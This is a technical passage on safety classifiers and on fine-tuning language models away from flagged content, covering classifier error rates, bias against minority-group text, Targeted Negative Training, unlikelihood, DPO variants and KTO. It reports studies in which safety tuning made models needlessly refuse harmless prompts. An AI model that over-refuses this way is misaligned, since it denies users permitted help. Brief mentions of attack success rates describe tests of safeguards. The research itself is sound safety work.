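The top score somewhat overstates HaloGuard's performance, because Lenin and colleagues wrote part of its training data in response to its errors on these same test sets. The test sets also contain mistakes. When the team reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version, about a fifth involved wrong labels in the test set. Average scores also don't show which kind of error a classifier makes. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 has an accuracy of 76 percent across harmful and harmless responses but a recall of only 53 percent, which means it misses nearly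 half of the harmful ones.

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8 on three image test sets, compared with 77.6 for OmniGuard, the next best classifier. Such figures depend heavily on the test procedure. Google's researchers measured an F1 of 64.2 for their image classifier, ShieldGemma 2, on a set of sexual images, while *KidsNanny* (2026) reports 76.7 for it on the same set. Differences in the threshold, the wording of the question or the exact choice of images could explain the gap.

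F1 also depends on how common bad items are. In several of these test sets about half the items are bad, but few generators produce bad items that often. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of posts, 2.7 percent broke the rules. On that sample, Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 9 percent using its own categories, and Shieldstral had 7 percent using Bluesky's policy. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were in fact bad, their precision was 93 and 85 percent, respectively. People wrote these posts, many of which include pictures, and neither classifier was built mainly for such content. Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55 percent on the random sample. But any classifier's precision falls when bad items are rare, as a small calculation shows.

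### What wrong flags do to the generator

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. The classifier flags 90 percent of the bad outputs and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

So 19 of the 64 flags, or 30 percent, are wrong. If half the outputs were bad, only about 2 percent of the same classifier's flags would be wrong. It is also optimistic to assume that a classifier wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless outputs. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flags 14 percent of the harmless responses in its six test sets, though those sets contain many deliberately difficult cases.

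Training makes the 19 harmless outputs less likely along with the 45 bad ones. If the harmless outputs have nothing in common, the effect on any one kind of output is small. If they share a word or a subject, the generator learns to avoid it. Lenin and colleagues found that response classifiers make mistakes on words such as "crack", "coke" and "shoot" when they are used in innocent senses. A generator fine-tuned on those flags might start to avoid photography, where "shoot" is a common term.

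The five missed outputs are among the examples that the loss is designed to preserve. A generator that matched the restricted distribution perfectly would still produce bad outputs at a rate of 5 in 936, or 0.5 percent, and more training on the same flags would not remove them.

Fine-tuning in rounds makes the flags less reliable. Suppose only 5 outputs in 1,000 are bad after one round, and the classifier's error rates are unchanged. The classifier would then flag four or five bad outputs and about 20 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. A developer who continued would mostly be training the generator away from harmless content.

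With a small dataset, one person can correct false alarms by reading through 64 flagged outputs in a few minutes and taking out the harmless ones, but finding the five misses means reading the other 936. Developers can also leave out doubtful items. When Lenin and colleagues labelled data for their classifier, they excluded from the loss any response on which two judges disagreed, and a developer can do the same for a generator by ignoring every output with a middling score.

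Some classifier errors come from relying on the wrong part of the input. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of responses, each containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful response in 13.9 percent of pairs, both in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent. Evidently it relied mostly on the prompt. Flags like these would push a generator away from good and bad answers alike whenever the prompt sounded dangerous. Relabelling about 19,000 borderline responses as safe halved the false alarms but lowered recall by 17 points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. Further training on matched pairs of safe and harmful answers, followed by averaging the new weights with the original ones, improved the classifier.

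### Text about minority groups

The best-known systematic error is flagging harmless text because it mentions a minority group. Abusive text often names such groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Suppose that 40 of the 950 harmless outputs in the example mention one such group, and that 10 of the 19 false alarms are among them. The classifier then flags 25 percent of the harmless outputs that mention the group and about 1 percent of the others. Its overall false alarm rate is still 2 percent, so the usual statistics don't reveal this difference.

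Zhang and colleagues cite two findings from 2021 about language models trained on detoxified text. Welbl and colleagues found that training on text filtered for toxicity made a model worse at predicting text, especially text associated with minority groups. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model on detoxified text, and the damage grew the longer they trained. Over-flagging is a likely cause, since it removes harmless text about these groups from the training set. A test of collateral change should therefore report results for text about particular groups separately.

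Newer classifiers still have this problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) presents an audit of five commercial moderation services using more than five million queries. The services relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hatred, and missed hostile messages that used coded language. A generator fine-tuned to suppress what these services flag would produce less content about these groups and still produce coded insults.

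Chance and Chang examined a harder case, slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They took 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the targeted group, and tested four moderation classifiers, four general-purpose models and Perspective. They measured agreement with the labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, where nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every friendly use, but it was designed for conversations with chatbots, not stand-alone posts. Most of the systems were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the best current ones may do better.

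When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy in ShieldGemma's instructions saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 for recognising friendly uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores for hateful posts fell by about half as much, which raises the risk of missing real abuse.

### Independent checks

Evaluating a generator with the same classifier that trained it hides the classifier's mistakes. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a perfectly adapted generator would have a flagged rate of zero according to that classifier, but a true rate of 0.5 percent. The gap can be wider in practice, because a generator trained directly on the classifier's score may learn to produce unwanted content that the classifier misses. Zhang and colleagues trained and scored their comment-reply model with the same span classifier, which had an F1 of only 65.8 on test comments, so their toxicity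 figures mainly show how well the model learned to score on that classifier.

A second classifier helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If it also had a recall of 90 percent, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, it would catch four or five of the five missed outputs. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same ones. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* calls it circular to use NudeNet for both steering and scoring, and adds two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, as judges. GPT-4o refused to score some images. The paper cautiously counts every refusal as an unsafe image, which may overstate the true rate.

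Human raters can judge the content itself, but this can take a lot of labeling. Yoon and colleagues trained their classifiers on tens or hundreds of labels but needed thousands to measure the results. For *SHIFT*, two people rated 120 images per concept without knowing whether the method had been applied, which keeps their expectations from influencing the ratings. But 120 images are too few to find rare failures. A second classifier can narrow the search. With a 2 percent false alarm rate, it would select about 23 of the 936 unflagged outputs for people to check.

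People also disagree about the cases that matter most. Majumdar and colleagues' raters had a kappa of 0.81 when they labelled ordinary posts as safe or unsafe, but only 0.27 when two of them judged which of two models had made the better decision on a disputed post. For such content, the choice of raters partly determines what counts as a flag, and Chance and Chang's results would probably have been different if outsiders had labelled the slurs.

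## Training on flagged words and tokens

Toxic replies are rarely toxic throughout. If a developer discards a forty-word reply because it contains a one-word insult, 39 harmless words are lost too. Zhang and colleagues argue that this wastes data and also changes the model in ways the developer didn't intend, because subjects and phrases that often appear near unwanted content become rarer in the training set. If the classifier flags only the insult, the rest of the reply can still serve as a good example.

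They tested discarding whole texts on their news summariser, a fine-tuned version of Google's T5-base (220 million weights). The summariser added unsupported details to 21.3 percent of its summaries. Further training on only the clean summaries in the dataset lowered this to 13.6 percent, but it also changed 93 percent of the summaries.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern when they trained small models from scratch. They scored each training document by how much it contributed to toxic output. Removing the worst half of the documents lowered toxicity by only a third and raised perplexity by 21 percent. Penalising at most 2 percent of the tokens reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. Some of that gain came from a better scoring method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working with tokens rather than documents.

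Marking offending words need not take people much longer than judging whole texts, since they have to find those words either way. Zeqiu Wu and others found in 2023 that the two tasks took similar amounts of time, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Strictly, a flag on a token means that the text up to and including that token is already unacceptable. If a tokenizer splits "idiot" into "id" and "iot", only "iot" should be flagged, because "id" could also begin "idealist". Zhang and colleagues instead flag every token of an unwanted phrase, which works as long as good replacements don't begin with the same token.

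### Negative likelihood and unlikelihood

Let $p_\theta(k)$ be the probability that the model gives to the flagged token $k$, given the prompt and the preceding text. Two older losses lower it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NL}} = \log p_\theta(k) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(k)\bigr)$$

The first, negative likelihood, is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used it on small chat models. They wrote 500 hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid", and had a program search for inputs that made the model likely to produce them. They then trained the model to make each sentence less likely after those inputs. They tested a model trained on technical support chats with a separate list of 500 hostile sentences. The search succeeded for 12.6 percent of them before the negative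 training and 2 percent after, so a few hundred examples were enough to affect sentences outside the training list. With 2,000 additional machine-written paraphrases in the training, the search succeeded for none, and perplexity on ordinary chats rose from 59.5 to 62.1.

Tianxing He and James Glass had to mix in ordinary training on good replies to preserve the model's abilities. They also found that penalising whole sentences damaged the model's use of common words, so they exempted the most frequent words. In "i hate you", for example, only "hate" received the penalty.

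*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second loss, unlikelihood, to stop language models from repeating themselves. The researchers trained on text written by people, so they knew the correct next word at each position and could raise its probability while lowering those of the unwanted words. A developer adapting a model to avoid insults usually lacks this information, because the flag marks "idiot" as wrong but doesn't supply a replacement.

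### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model has written "You are an" and has only four candidates for the next word. The classifier flags the third.

| | expert | optimist | idiot (flagged) | editor | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Restricted target | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Everything on one word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

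The restricted target removes "idiot" and divides the other probabilities by 0.8. The unlikelihood and negative likelihood losses depend only on the probability of the flagged word, so neither can distinguish this target from a model that always writes "expert".

In practice, the training steps determine where the probability goes. The network computes a raw score for each word, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If training can move each score freely, a small step on negative likelihood changes the scores in proportion to

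$$\Delta a_i \propto \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } i \text{ is unflagged} \\ -(1 - p_k) & \text{if } i = k \end{cases}$$

In the example, the changes are +0.4 for "expert", +0.3 for "optimist", −0.8 for "idiot" and +0.1 for "editor". The most likely word gets the largest increase, whereas equal increases would have kept the ratios between the three unflagged words unchanged. Of the probability that "idiot" loses in the first small step, two thirds goes to "expert", one third to "optimist" and none to "editor". If training continues until "idiot" has a probability of 0.01, "expert" has about 0.64, "optimist" 0.30 and "editor" 0.06. The model then writes the harmless word "editor" little more than half as often as before, whereas the restricted target would have raised its probability.

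*SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, calls this concentration on the most likely word the "squeezing effect". According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is stronger when the penalised output is already unlikely.

Unlikelihood moves the scores in the same direction as negative likelihood, but its steps are $p_k/(1-p_k)$ times as large. This factor shrinks as the insult becomes less likely, from 0.25 at the start of the example to about 0.01 once "idiot" has a probability of 0.01. Negative likelihood has no minimum, so it keeps taking nearly full-sized steps and can outweigh the good examples in the loss.

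Both methods normally add the ordinary likelihood loss on the unflagged tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that without it, the model produced only broken text after a few steps. This loss helps with fluency in general, but it provides no target for the flagged word's position.

### Targeted Negative Training

Zhang and colleagues provide that target. Their method, Targeted Negative Training, works as follows:

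1. The original model writes a reply to each training prompt, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model.
2. The classifier flags the unwanted tokens in each reply.
3. The frozen copy and the model in training both process the reply. A single pass gives each model's probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position.
4. At a flagged position, the software sets the flagged token's probability in the frozen copy to zero and rescales the others. This is the target. At every other position, the target is the frozen copy's own probabilities.
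5. An update moves the model in training closer to the targets, and the process repeats from step 3.

With $p^{\text{new}}_t$ for the target at position $t$ and $p_{\theta,t}$ for the model in training, the loss for one reply is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{t \text{ flagged}} D_n\bigl(p^{\text{new}}_t, p_{\theta,t}\bigr) + \sum_{t \text{ unflagged}} D_p\bigl(p^{\text{new}}_t, p_{\theta,t}\bigr)$$

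where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the flagged positions. $D_n$ and $D_p$ are KL divergences, and each can be the forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{new}}_t \,\|\, p_{\theta,t})$, or the reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta,t} \,\|\, p^{\text{new}}_t)$. The reverse version would be infinite with a target of exactly zero, so the software first adds one millionth to every target probability and rescales.

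The choice between the forward and reverse versions affects how heavily training penalises leftover insults. In the four-word example, the original model is 0.22 nats from the target under the forward version and about 2.3 nats under the reverse. Once the probability of "idiot" has fallen to 0.01 and the other words have kept their ratios, the distances are 0.01 and 0.08 nats. The reverse penalty is therefore about eight to ten times as large, which probably explains why the reverse version can lower the flagged rate further in the experiments.

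The loss also includes the words after an insult. A perfectly adapted model would never reach those positions, since it would not have written the insult, but including them helped keep the model close to the original model.

Researchers who train models to forget memorised text use similar targets. *UNDIAL* (2024) subtracts a constant from the unwanted token's logit and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. Subtracting 5 from the logit of "idiot" gives probabilities of 0.499, 0.374, 0.002 and 0.125, which are almost the same as the restricted target. *Unilogit* (2025) lowers the unwanted token's probability to what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. *SHRED* (2026) also lowers logits, and doesn't need a separate set of ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities.

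*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that when the target was recomputed from the model being trained, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. To prevent this, the method uses probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model throughout.

### Results on toxic replies

The comment-reply model is also a T5-base. The span classifier with a test F1 of 65.8 provides both its training flags and its final scores. The table compares methods at settings that lowered the flagged rate by at least three quarters. A BLEU of 100 would mean the replies matched the original model's exactly. The last column counts stray mid-sentence question marks, a common sign of broken text.

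| Loss on flagged tokens | Loss on other tokens | Flagged replies | BLEU | Identical replies | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | Likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2% | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Likelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20% | 1,122 |
| Reverse KL | Likelihood | 1.9% | 39.2 | 23% | 1 |
| Reverse KL | Reverse KL | 1.4% | 56.0 | 35% | 3 |
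| Reverse KL | Forward KL | 1.0% | 60.2 | 40% | 3 |
| Forward KL | Forward KL | 1.9% | 61.1 | 40% | 3 |

Unlikelihood training put stray question marks into about one reply in twenty. In one exchange, the original model answered "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll". The model trained with unlikelihood wrote "?? inbot" in place of "troll", and a version trained towards the rescaled target wrote "joker".

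The third and fourth rows use the same likelihood loss on the unflagged tokens and differ only in the loss on the flagged ones, so comparing them helps separate the effects of the two losses. Replacing unlikelihood with a proper target nearly eliminated the stray question marks but raised BLEU by only two points. The large gain in BLEU came from changing the loss on the unflagged tokens, where the KL divergence keeps all of the model's probabilities near their original values, while ordinary likelihood only raises the probability of the word that appeared. Zhang and colleagues did not test unlikelihood on the flagged tokens together with a KL divergence on the unflagged ones, which might have closed much of the gap in similarity.

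Even the best versions left only 40 percent of the replies to comments identical, while an ideal update would have left about 92 percent identical. One changed word early in a reply can alter everything after it, so most of the probabilities may not have moved much.

Both families of methods did worse when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with labelled comments written by people instead of the model's own replies. They scored each family by the area under a curve of its best BLEU at every level of toxicity reduction. The area fell from 73.9 to 41.9 for Targeted Negative Training and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the older losses. A developer with time to label only a small set should therefore label the model's own outputs rather than insults collected from the web.

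### Results on unsupported details in summaries

For the news summariser, a program flagged every name or other specific detail that appeared in the summary but not in the article. This rule can flag true statements, as it did with both countries in a summary about the airline Aer Lingus cancelling flights between the UK and the Republic of Ireland. The model trained with negative likelihood produced a summary that broke down into "the the the". A model trained with the rescaled target wrote "the two countries" instead, which is vaguer but readable.

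The advantage in similarity was smaller here. Unlikelihood lowered the rate of unsupported details from 21.3 to 3.4 percent, with a BLEU of 50.3. The only version of Targeted Negative Training that Zhang and colleagues list with a similar reduction used reverse KL on the flagged tokens and ordinary likelihood elsewhere. It reached 3.7 percent with a BLEU of 49.2. Its text was cleaner, with 67 stray question marks in about 11,300 summaries, compared with 324 for unlikelihood. Negative likelihood reached 3.1 percent, but about one summary in nine repeated a word over and over.

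At milder settings, the versions with a KL divergence on every token kept much more of the original text. The older losses never exceeded a BLEU of 54 on this task, even at settings that barely reduced the unsupported details.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the summary experiment with the one-billion-weight version of PaLM 2, a newer Google model, which started at 25.4 percent. For reductions of up to half, Targeted Negative Training again kept the summaries closer to the originals than the older losses did. It struggled to go further, and beyond that point the older losses gave more similar summaries, although with many more obvious breakdowns. One larger model is too little evidence to tell whether the advantage in similarity would hold in current models, which are far bigger still.

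They also trained PaLM 2 on smaller portions of the data. With less data, every version removed fewer unsupported details. The versions with ordinary likelihood on the unflagged tokens also drifted further from the original model. Those with a KL divergence on all tokens stayed closer to it, and the version with forward KL throughout got closer each time the dataset shrank. This is reassuring because a developer with too few examples gets a weak update rather than a damaged model. However, the full dataset had more than 200,000 articles, so the test is weak evidence about what happens with a few hundred.

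### Costs and limits

The frozen copy increases the memory and computation needed for training. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs another 14 gigabytes for the copy, and every update requires an additional pass through it. LoRA can avoid the second copy because the software can compute the original model's probabilities by skipping the added matrices.

If the fourth word in the example had been "oaf" and the classifier had missed it, the target probability for "oaf" would have risen from 0.1 to 0.125. The developer can flag "oaf" in a later round, which gives "expert" a target of 0.571 and "optimist" 0.429. The developer doesn't need a complete list at the start, because removing the two insults in the opposite order gives the same targets, but finding the missed words is still hard.

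The target works on one token at a time, so the adapted model would still write "You are an" as often as before. Drawing on 2022 work by Meng and others, Zhang and colleagues suggest separately estimating, for each candidate word, the chance that the finished reply will be acceptable. They would multiply the word's probability by that chance and then rescale. This would also allow training with flags on whole replies, but they did not test it.

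### A classifier inside the model

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, perform a similar multiplication while the model is generating text. They add a second output layer, called a classifier head, to the language model. At each position the usual layer gives every word a probability $P_{\text{LM}}$, and the new one gives every word a score $P_{\text{class}}$ between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it would be. The model then chooses from

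$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the classifier.

In the four-word example, suppose the classifier gives "idiot" a score of 0.05 and the other words 0.95. With $\gamma = 1$, the words' probabilities become 0.494, 0.370, 0.013 and 0.123, close to the restricted target. The best safety model used $\gamma = 5$, which magnifies differences between the classifier's scores. A harmless word scored 0.6 would become about ten times less likely relative to a word scored 0.95.

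Arora and colleagues tested a chatbot with 400 million weights on toxic Wikipedia comments. An independent classifier judged 90 percent of replies safe with the new head, up from 61 percent for the original model. Human raters judged 107 of 150 replies from the modified model safe, or 71 percent, compared with 54 for the original. Quality on ordinary conversations hardly changed. Each reply took 0.32 seconds instead of 0.23, while FUDGE, an earlier method that runs a separate classifier on candidate words, took 2 seconds.

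Training only the new classifier head, with the language model frozen, gave a safe share of 78 percent, so more than half of the improvement did not require changing the language model. On a separate test of repetitive text, the method did better than unlikelihood applied to single tokens but slightly worse than unlikelihood applied to whole generated passages, which takes longer to train. The classifier head remains separate from the language model, so anyone with the weights can switch it off by setting $\gamma$ to zero.

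### Teaching the model to emit a warning

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) leave the harmful text in place and train the model to mark it. They teach the model to produce an unused token from its vocabulary as a warning at some point during a harmful reply. The loss has three parts. The first raises the probability of the warning token in harmful replies. The other two use a KL divergence from the original model, one to keep the text after the warning close to what that model would have written and the other to keep replies to harmless prompts unchanged.

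Training a model to produce a warning token requires a much smaller change than replacing harmful replies with refusals, but it helps only if the company running the model checks for the token and withholds the reply. Xhonneux and colleagues treat a reply as caught when the token's probability exceeds a threshold, which was only 0.001 for two of their three models. The method caught nearly all harmful replies even when an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer. It offers no protection once people can download the weights, because they can ignore the warning and read the text.

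### Finding the words without token labels

All of these methods need labels, and Targeted Negative Training needs them for individual tokens. Recent work on preference training tries to find the important tokens automatically. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, but treats all the words in the rejected reply alike. The newer methods give each word a weight $w_t$, so that the rejected reply contributes

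$$\sum_t w_t \left[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_o(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

to the loss, where $p_o$ is the original model.

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gets the weights by comparing two additional models, one that favours good replies and one that favours bad ones. A word receives a heavy penalty if the bad model assigns it a much higher probability than the good one does. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) avoids additional models by choosing words according to the confidence of the model being trained. *TokenRatio* (2026) derives a preference between individual tokens from comparisons of whole replies.

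Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that a rejected answer to a mathematics problem may contain mostly correct steps, and that penalising those steps makes the correct answer less likely too. For each word in a rejected reply, they calculate whether lowering its probability would work against the preferred reply, and if so they reduce the penalty. Their formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it reduces the penalty on useful words without removing it. The method improved on DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. They used about 209,000 pairs of replies and didn't test toxicity.

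*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty on words in rejected replies whose probability has risen unusually far above its level in the original model. Llama Guard rated 86.8 percent of the resulting model's replies safe, compared with 76.2 percent after ordinary DPO and 82.9 percent with the method of Liu and colleagues. But a rise in probability is only indirect evidence that a word is harmful. A classifier trained on the unwanted content can flag an insult even if its probability has not risen.

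Better weights also don't determine which words gain the probability that flagged words lose. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, DPO controls only the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, so both can become less likely while the gap widens. Reducing the penalty on harmless words limits the damage, but a developer who wants the remaining words to keep their original relative probabilities still needs a target distribution like the one in Targeted Negative Training.

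## Training on a few whole responses

Flagging single words works well for insults, where the rest of the reply is usually harmless. It works less well for a reply that explains how to break into a house, because the explanation as a whole is harmful. Many classifiers also return only one verdict per reply. In such cases, a developer can train the model on complete replies to harmful prompts, teaching it to imitate safe replies, move away from harmful ones, or both.

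Harmful replies are easier to collect, because the unadapted model writes them and the classifier picks them out. Safe replies have to come from a person or a safer model. But unlike a harmful reply, a safe one also gives the model an example of what to write instead.

### Imitating safe replies

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many safe replies a model needs. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt with a safe reply. The prompts came from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, most of which were refusals. Training used the ordinary likelihood loss and updated only LoRA matrices.

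Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. General ability hardly changed. A judge model preferred the original model's answers to a reference model's 30 percent of the time, and it preferred the safety-tuned versions' answers 31 to 34 percent of the time. LLaMA 13B and another open model, Falcon 7B, behaved similarly.

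The safety examples also made the model overcautious on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. With 2,000 safety examples, more than half of its replies to 50 such prompts were needlessly cautious. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, now a standard test of over-refusal. The problem began with far fewer examples. Two of the researchers compared replies without knowing which model had written them, and they often preferred the model with no safety examples to the versions with 500 and 2,000, because those tended to refuse. The amount of data that made the model safe was therefore already enough to make it overcautious, and this did not show up in the general benchmarks.

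The form of the prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote the collected questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. A model trained on the original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than one trained on the rewritten versions. A developer with a small budget should therefore vary the phrasing of the prompts as well as their subjects.

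### Moving away from harmful replies

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, trained on harmful replies instead. They used four base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned a copy of each on ordinary instructions, gave it harmful prompts and kept its replies. They then used OpenAI's moderation classifier to pick out 1,000 harmful replies. The final training set combined these with 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers and contained no safe replies to harmful prompts.

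Their simpler loss applies the unlikelihood penalty, $-\log(1 - p)$, to the probability $p$ of a whole reply. A reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-15}$. That would make the penalty practically zero, so the calculation presumably uses an average per token. Even then, replacing "idiot" with "oaf" lowers the penalty as much as replacing it with "expert".

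Their main loss uses the meanings of words to tell these cases apart. Inside a language model every token $w$ has an embedding, a list of numbers, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Scaling each embedding to length one gives $\hat{e}_w$, and the distance between two tokens is

$$d(w, w') = 1 - \hat{e}_w \cdot \hat{e}_{w'} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{e}_w - \hat{e}_{w'}\|^2$$

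The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work means the amount moved times the distance:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P, Q) = \min_\gamma \sum_{w, w'} \gamma(w, w')\, d(w, w')$$

Here $\gamma(w, w')$ is the amount that goes from $w$ to $w'$. Training should increase the distance between the model's predictions and the words of the harmful reply. Finding the best $\gamma$ at every position would be slow, so Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound and increase that instead. With a vocabulary $V$, the bound is

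$$\mathrm{EMD}(P, Q) \ge \frac{1}{2|V|^2} \Bigl\| \sum_{w} P(w)\,\hat{e}_w - \sum_{w} Q(w)\,\hat{e}_w \Bigr\|^2$$

They drop the constant and let $P$ put all its probability on the token $y_t$ that the harmful reply contains. The complete loss, with $N$ harmful replies, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \Bigl\| \hat{e}_{y_{i,t}} - \sum_{w} p_\theta(w \mid c_i, y_{i,<t})\,\hat{e}_w \Bigr\|^2$$

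where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary likelihood loss on the general instructions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.5, "oaf" 0.3 and "expert" 0.2, and the harmful reply contains "idiot". Suppose also that the distance from "idiot" is 0.2 for "oaf" and 0.9 for "expert". The EMD is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. Moving all of the probability of "idiot" to "oaf" raises the EMD to only 0.34, but moving it to "expert" raises it to 0.69. Training therefore favours words with a different meaning over near-synonyms. The squared distance in the loss can't exceed 4, so the penalty is bounded, unlike negative likelihood.

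The lower bound turns out to be unnecessary. When $P$ puts everything on one token $k$, there is only one way to move the earth, and the exact distance is $1 - \hat{e}_k \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average embedding of the model's predictions. Expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{e}_k - \mu\|^2 = \mathrm{EMD} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \|\mu\|^2\bigr)$$

So the exact distance would take no more computation. The version in the loss also rewards a large $\|\mu\|$, which slightly favours concentrating the probability on one word or a few similar ones. Neither version specifies a target distribution, so neither protects the relative probabilities of the harmless words.

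Lu and colleagues tested the models on 518 harmful prompts and compared both penalties with training on safe replies, following Bianchi and colleagues. The table shows the total number of harmful replies across their four test sets.

| Model | Safe replies (1,000) | Likelihood penalty (1,000) | EMD (1,000) | Safe replies (100) | Likelihood penalty (100) | EMD (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
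| Llama 7B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 75 | 74 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 88 | 16 | 10 |

With 1,000 examples, the three methods hardly differed. With 100, only the EMD loss kept harmful replies to about 2 percent or less. The likelihood penalty needed about 300 examples to do as well, leaving 1 to 12 harmful replies, compared with 3 to 8 for EMD. On Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the four models, EMD's advantage was small even with 100 examples. Most of the failures after training on 100 safe replies came from one test set, made up of requests for hateful statements about particular groups.

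A developer with only 100 harmful replies would need further prompts to tune the penalty weight. Lu and colleagues searched for the best weight separately for each number of examples, and for Llama 7B it rose from 0.83 with 1,000 examples to 9 with 100. A hundred examples were enough for straightforward requests but gave little protection against deliberate attacks. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time against a model trained with EMD on 1,000 harmful replies, but 63 percent of the time with 100. The rate for 100 safe replies was 70 percent.

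### Learning from one label per response

A classifier that flags whole replies gives each one a single label, but DPO and most other preference methods need pairs of replies. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for pairs. It stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

KTO measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began:

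$$r(c, y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid c)}{p_o(y \mid c)}$$

where $p_o$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the model in training from this copy. Each reply then has the value

$$v(c, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

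and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(c, y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having many more replies of one kind.

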